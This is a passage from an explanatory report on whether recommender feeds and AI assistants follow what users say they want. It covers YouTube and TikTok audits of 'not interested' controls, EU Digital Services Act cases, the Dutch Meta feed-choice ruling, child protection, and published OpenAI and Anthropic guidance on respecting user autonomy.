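| Barua and colleagues | People's written wishes | Mainly by how many videos matched those wishes |
| Bied and colleagues | Declared criteria, applications and hires | By an index based on applications and hires |
| Schleef | One answer about attitude to risk | By a value calculated from the same answer |

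An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem. Suppose an app can show the user one of three videos:

| Video | Actual benefit to her | Her rating | Minutes she watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Lively science video | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Celebrity clip | 4 | 3 | 10 |

A feed that follows her ratings shows the documentary and looks right when checked with a survey, while a feed that follows her viewing shows the clip and looks right when checked against the viewing log. Neither test reveals that the lively science video was best for her. Repeating the survey with a million similar users wouldn't help, because they would all overrate the documentary in the same way, and a larger sample reduces random errors but not errors that the feed and the test share.

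One such shared error is the wish to look good. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants reliable news has a reason to approve of it when the same researcher shows it to her. Another is the wish to be consistent. After describing a feed in detail, a person may be inclined to like the result simply because she asked for it. Schleef's calculation has a similar weakness, because it values every lottery using one answer about a single bet, and in the experiments on preference reversal, people's prices for bets often contradicted their choices. His other main result, that the biased algorithm lowered the average payout of the lotteries people chose by $0.70, avoids this problem because that is a loss in money whatever their attitude to risk.

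None of this shows that following what people say they want is a mistake. If a person's considered judgement about her feed is the right standard for her welfare, asking her for it is the right test. But an experiment that uses this standard to measure welfare can't also provide evidence for the standard.

A better test would use a measure that played no part in building the feed. Milli and colleagues partly did this by asking users how political tweets made them feel about the other side, as well as whether they wanted the tweets. Kim and colleagues used outside ratings of news sources, although a feed can be reliable without being good for the reader. Researchers could also ask about mood or sleep some weeks later, in a survey that doesn't mention the feed.

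Such measures require far more people than most of these studies had. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less, well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. A standard experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The Compass study had seven or eight in each group and found no statistically significant difference in how well people felt they had spent their time, but a study that small could miss an effect many times larger than 0.09 standard deviations.

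### Whether users stay

A 40-minute session, or even a ten-day field study, is too short to show whether people keep using a feed. Platforms can follow millions of users for months, but they publish few of their results. After a workshop with experts from industry and universities, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) collected what was public in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

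They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes users more likely to keep coming back. They also found that adding other signals, including surveys about whether users want to see particular items, can increase retention further. So a company doesn't necessarily lose users by paying more attention to what they say. This is consistent with Khambatta and colleagues' study, in which participants clicked less but expected to return more.

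The public evidence probably makes survey signals look better than they are. A company that tests ten is likely to keep those that increase retention and drop the rest, and it has more reason to publicise a success than a failure. The results therefore show that some survey signals increase retention, but not that following what users say generally does.

Feeds that use survey answers may also follow an individual's stated preferences less closely than they appear to. Barua and colleagues note that surveys within a feed are usually too sparse, and the answers too general, to model one person's preferences. For most users, the ranking therefore relies on a model's prediction of what they would have answered. If most people with a user's viewing history say celebrity clips are worth their time, the model may predict that she would say so too, even though she has asked for science. The feed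 would then override her stated preference based on other people's answers.

Retention is a useful test of a feed built on surveys because it isn't another survey answer. It may also be better evidence of welfare than the length of a visit. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, a user may keep scrolling on impulse, but she decides on reflection whether to open the app. She should therefore eventually leave a feed that wastes her time. In practice, people also open apps out of habit or because their friends are there, so retention can be high even when users regret using the app.

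Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom shift users' overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical platform experiment to detect. The effects may be close to zero, or real but small, like the effect of using a phone less. Either way, a company can measure precisely how a new ranking changes viewing time, but it will usually struggle to show that the ranking made users better off. This is true whether the company wants to follow what users say or override it for the sake of their welfare.

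## What deployed systems do with stated wishes, and what courts and regulators require

Experimental feeds follow what people say they want because researchers build them to. Commercial feeds have controls such as "not interested", but users can't see how much these change what they're shown. Outsiders can measure the effect by using the controls and recording what the feed shows next. Regulators can also demand a company's internal documents, and courts can order it to change its app.

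### Pressing the button and watching the feed

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does this button work?*, the largest independent test of YouTube's controls. For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to five groups. In the control group the button sent YouTube nothing, and in each of the others it sent a different one of YouTube's own four signals. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each with one video that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, they counted the second as a bad recommendation.

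| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the study, puts the rate of bad recommendations in the control group at about 2.3%, meaning that about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations resembled a given rejected video. If the percentages in the table hold for all recommendations, blocking the channel would leave about 13 of those 23, and pressing "not interested" would leave about 20.

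Mozilla suggests that the two stronger controls work better because they are closer to specific instructions, while "dislike" and "not interested" express a taste. A taste is harder to obey because the system has to guess how far it extends. One volunteer rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau and later got a clip by the same presenter about transgender people. Mozilla lists the second clip as a bad recommendation, but the volunteer may have objected only to the first subject. YouTube has less excuse for failing to follow a clear instruction. Videos from a rejected channel made up 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group, and 0.1% after people had told YouTube not to recommend the channel.

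Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result for "not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch 40 videos on one political or religious topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "not interested" repeatedly removed, on average, 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage. None of the methods tested made much difference to the recommendations beside a playing video.

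The two results are compatible. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and stopped watching the topic, so their behaviour matched their request. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as they liked, and someone who rejects one horror clip may watch five others that week. Mozilla also counted recommendations shown beside playing videos, where the controls have the least effect. The button therefore seems to work well when a user's viewing habits match her request, but she needs it most when they conflict.

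Many people never press the button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know it existed, although most of the rest had used it. Mozilla's extension let people reject a video with one click, while YouTube requires at least two. Excluding the heaviest users of the controls, people with the extra button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for people without it, and they didn't watch less. Users state few preferences partly because of how companies design their screens.

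### Asking TikTok for less

TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch, so it is a harder test of whether words count. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, audited its phone app with simulated accounts. They trained accounts to like cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history onto several new ones. This let them compare accounts that had the same past but behaved differently from then on. A first test used cooking:

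| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts in the last row gave TikTok contradictory evidence, because they watched the videos before rejecting them. TikTok acted on the rejection, and their feeds ended up with about as much cooking as the feed of an account with no history. In 10 of 15 further runs on the three topics, pressing the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, the two worked about equally well.

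After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and began to watch the topic again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs when the account had only skipped videos, and in 5 of the 15 when it had pressed "not interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and worry that it could undo a user's attempt to give up a habit. But someone who has started to enjoy cooking again could behave the same way, and a feed that never responded would keep applying her old request. TikTok can't tell these users apart by what they watch, but it could ask whether the earlier request still stands, which would be little trouble for either user.

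Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that the buttons work equally well for real users, who have several interests at once and object less persistently than a program does. Audits also go out of date, and Mozilla's 11% figure for YouTube is several years old. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits after three years. The results had changed significantly and depended on small details of how the simulated users behaved.

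### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, against the largest companies. On 6 November 2026 it announced preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the law by failing to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows a user more and more of the same potentially harmful material. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, gives videos about sadness, isolation and body image as examples.

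The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because their concern was repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" option stops working after a while. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) adds that, in the Commission's view, TikTok puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

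Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite priority in their cooking test. The feed may behave differently over longer periods or for other topics, or TikTok may have changed it. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The findings are not final. In mid-November TikTok still had to respond formally, after which the Commission could drop the case or impose a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide revenue.

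The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would change a feed a great deal. In the earlier example based on X's formula, the celebrity clip outranked the science video only because the model predicted that the user would watch it for longer. Without viewing time, the two would tie, and a slightly higher chance that she would press "not interested" on the clip would put the science video first.

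These demands combine deference with protection. Giving more weight to explicit wishes defers to users, but removing viewing time as a signal altogether does not, because some users may like a feed that learns from what they watch and could no longer have one. The legal basis is also protective. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the Act, which require large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take effective measures against them. The Commission objects to a weak "not interested" button because it fails as a safety measure.

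When a user asks for fewer dieting videos, TikTok can protect her by doing what she asks. But if someone with an eating disorder asks for more, a feed built on explicit preferences would show her the sequence of videos that worries the Commission. None of the Commission's four demands settles what TikTok should do in that case.

*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026), which draws on Amnesty International's research, calls for regulators to make feeds based on expressed preferences the default. That would help people who never open the settings page, but many of them haven't expressed any preferences. The platform would have to ask for their preferences or start them on a feed that isn't personalized.

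### A choice that the app has to remember

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands over a much simpler wish, to stay on a feed that didn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like). Facebook and Instagram let users switch to such a feed but returned them to the profiled one when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it, as Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* describes.

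Three articles of the Digital Services Act bear on the dispute:

- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.
- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If they offer several versions, users must be able to switch at any time, directly from the part of the screen where the recommendations appear.
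- Article 25 forbids platforms to design their screens in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken the Act by failing to preserve users' choice of feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The court gave Meta two weeks to change its apps. Meta said it could not do so in that time. The appeal court allowed it longer (EDRi, 2025, *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit*), and Dutch users got the new design in January 2026.

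The appeal court upheld the order on 10 March 2026. It also doubled the cap on future penalties for disobeying the order, from €5 million to €10 million, as MLex's *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026) reports. Meta didn't have to pay this amount as a fine. The case is a request for urgent, provisional relief, so a full trial could still go differently.

Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") sets out what the order requires. Users must be able to switch easily in the place where they see the feed, and Meta must respect their choice even after they check their messages or close the app. In August 2026 the group concluded that Meta now seemed to comply with every part of the order, which is fairly strong evidence because it comes from the opposing side. Meta has appealed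 to the Netherlands' highest court, and the two sides still dispute whether it made the changes in time.

The order prevents the repeated resets that can lead users to give up on switching. According to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the ruling treats user autonomy as fundamental to democratic processes and holds that platforms must not get around it with designs that cause "choice fatigue". Bits of Freedom brought the case shortly before a national election and argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

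A judge can enforce this duty without deciding which feed is better for anyone. A person can check compliance by selecting the feed, closing the app, and reopening it to see what appears. The check still took Bits of Freedom months, because Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different designs to different people. Two months after many users had the new design, at least 4% still had the old one.

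The duty is also limited to protecting a choice between whole feeds, so it doesn't help a user who wants more science and fewer celebrities unless one of the feeds happens to suit her.

### Obeying people and benefiting them

Audits and court cases can show whether a system follows a request. Mozilla counted similar videos, Kaplan and colleagues counted cooking videos, and the Dutch courts looked at whether a setting persisted. None of them measured whether people were better off when the system followed their requests. A simulated account has no welfare to measure, and the volunteers in Mozilla's study might have enjoyed some of the videos Mozilla counted as failures.

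Companies often measure even less than this. Isola points out that TikTok, in its risk report for 2025, judges its user tools by how many people adopt them and doesn't measure whether they work. TikTok also supports its estimate of the remaining risk with figures on how it removes videos that break its rules. Those figures don't measure rabbit holes made of videos that its rules allow.

The staged introduction of Meta's new design could have provided better evidence. If Meta picked at random which users got it first, researchers could have compared their well-being with that of users who still had the old one. The study would have to be very large because most people leave such settings alone. Allcott and colleagues found that paying people to use their phones less improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. If switching feeds had the same effect and one user in ten switched, the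 average effect across everyone who got the new design would be 0.009 standard deviations. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people, or about 190,000 in each group instead of 1,900. Meta has enough users for this, but few outside researchers could run such a study alone.

Experiments on safety features also raise an ethical problem. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users, which included him. This doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. But a company that already suspects harm needs a strong reason to leave millions of people unprotected to run a comparison, and it should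 stop the experiment once it has an answer.

### Rules that apply whatever the user wants

Two of the Commission's other cases in 2026 were about features that it thinks weaken people's ability to choose at all. In February it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that constant rewards put users into "autopilot mode", that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use such as how much time minors spend on the app at night, and that its time limits are too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*).

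In July, the Commission issued similar findings, also preliminary, against Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default.

The proposed remedies differ in how much choice they leave users. If Meta turns autoplay off by default, anyone who wants it can turn it back on, and the change doesn't override users who had expressed no view. For TikTok, the Commission suggests disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night. A break that users can't refuse applies equally to a compulsive scroller and a night-shift worker relaxing after work. Isola describes a third approach in the planned Digital Fairness Act, which may require companies to give users effective controls for disabling such features themselves.

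The autopilot argument is a form of soft paternalism, since it assumes that the scrolling isn't fully voluntary. The phone experiment gives it some support, because most people in it set limits on themselves when they had the chance. But those people chose their own limits, and many of them may not want a regulator's. A compulsory break also might not reduce use, since sleep reminders on one video platform were followed by more late-night viewing. The Commission could ask TikTok to test several kinds of break on volunteers before requiring one for everybody.

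### Why age changes the argument

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Depending on how "solely" is interpreted, a platform could comply by adding one survey answer to its formula with a weight close to zero, which would hardly change the ranking. To have much effect, the law would need to specify how much the other signals must count, or require companies to show that children's requests alter what they see.

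The ethical case against paternalism is weaker for children. Mill applied his principle only to adults, because he thought children still needed protection from their own actions. A twelve-year-old has less experience of what she will regret, and adults already make many decisions for her. Her tastes are also still forming, so a feed may shape them more. The experiments on preference shift were done on adults, so they can't confirm this.

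A user's youth is a stronger reason to override some requests than others. A fourteen-year-old's age is a reason to hesitate when she asks for more videos about extreme diets, but not a reason to ignore her when she asks for fewer. A feed that keeps showing her these videos because she watches them to the end neither protects her nor does what she asked. Ranking by engagement is hard to defend as respect for children's choices, because it follows the behaviour in which self-control matters most.

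Children also need practice making decisions, and sixteen-year-olds need it more urgently than nine-year-olds. Controls that they can understand and that visibly work would give them some of that practice. Dittmer objects on related grounds to government bans on social media for teenagers, because a ban leaves the design unchanged for everyone else.

Age is also a crude measure of who needs protection. TikTok's risk report defines younger users by the age they declare, so a child who claims to be an adult counts as one. The Commission wants to protect "vulnerable adults" too, and the argument from age doesn't apply to them. A platform would have to infer that an adult is vulnerable, with the same risk of error as with the suspected eating disorder.

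### What AI developers tell their assistants to do

A user can tell an AI assistant what she wants in her own words, without having to use a button. The developer still has to decide what the assistant should do when her request seems bad for her. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on this and revise them from time to time.

Under the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant should briefly point out when a request seems to conflict with a person's broader, long-term goals. Once the person understands the concern, the assistant should "respect the user's decision". This is close to what Mill allowed, which was to warn people and then let them choose. The assistant has an advantage over a feed because it can explain the concern before it acts.

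In its January 2026 constitution for its assistant, Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally "err on the side of their autonomy". Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it more than they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just supply it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

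That exception again raises the conflict between a user's earlier and later wishes. Suppose a student says on Sunday that she wants to learn to program, and on Monday night asks for the finished code. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant would remind her of her goal, then write the code if she still wanted it. Anthropic's appeal to reflection gives more weight to what she said on Sunday, but it doesn't settle whether Claude should refuse, offer hints first or write the code. Offering hints seems the best first step, because she can decline them in a few words. If she does, she may have a good reason that she hadn't foreseen on Sunday, such as a deadline.

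These documents describe what the companies intend, but an assistant may behave differently. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, how often an agent put instructions ahead of past choices depended on its underlying model, though the experiment used lotteries and did not involve anyone's long-term good. Researchers could adapt the method Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok by giving copies of an assistant the same conversation history, adding a long-term goal to half of them, and making the same tempting request to all. The difference between the two groups would show how much the stated goal affects the assistant's response, and a second refusal from the user would show whether the assistant accepts her decision.
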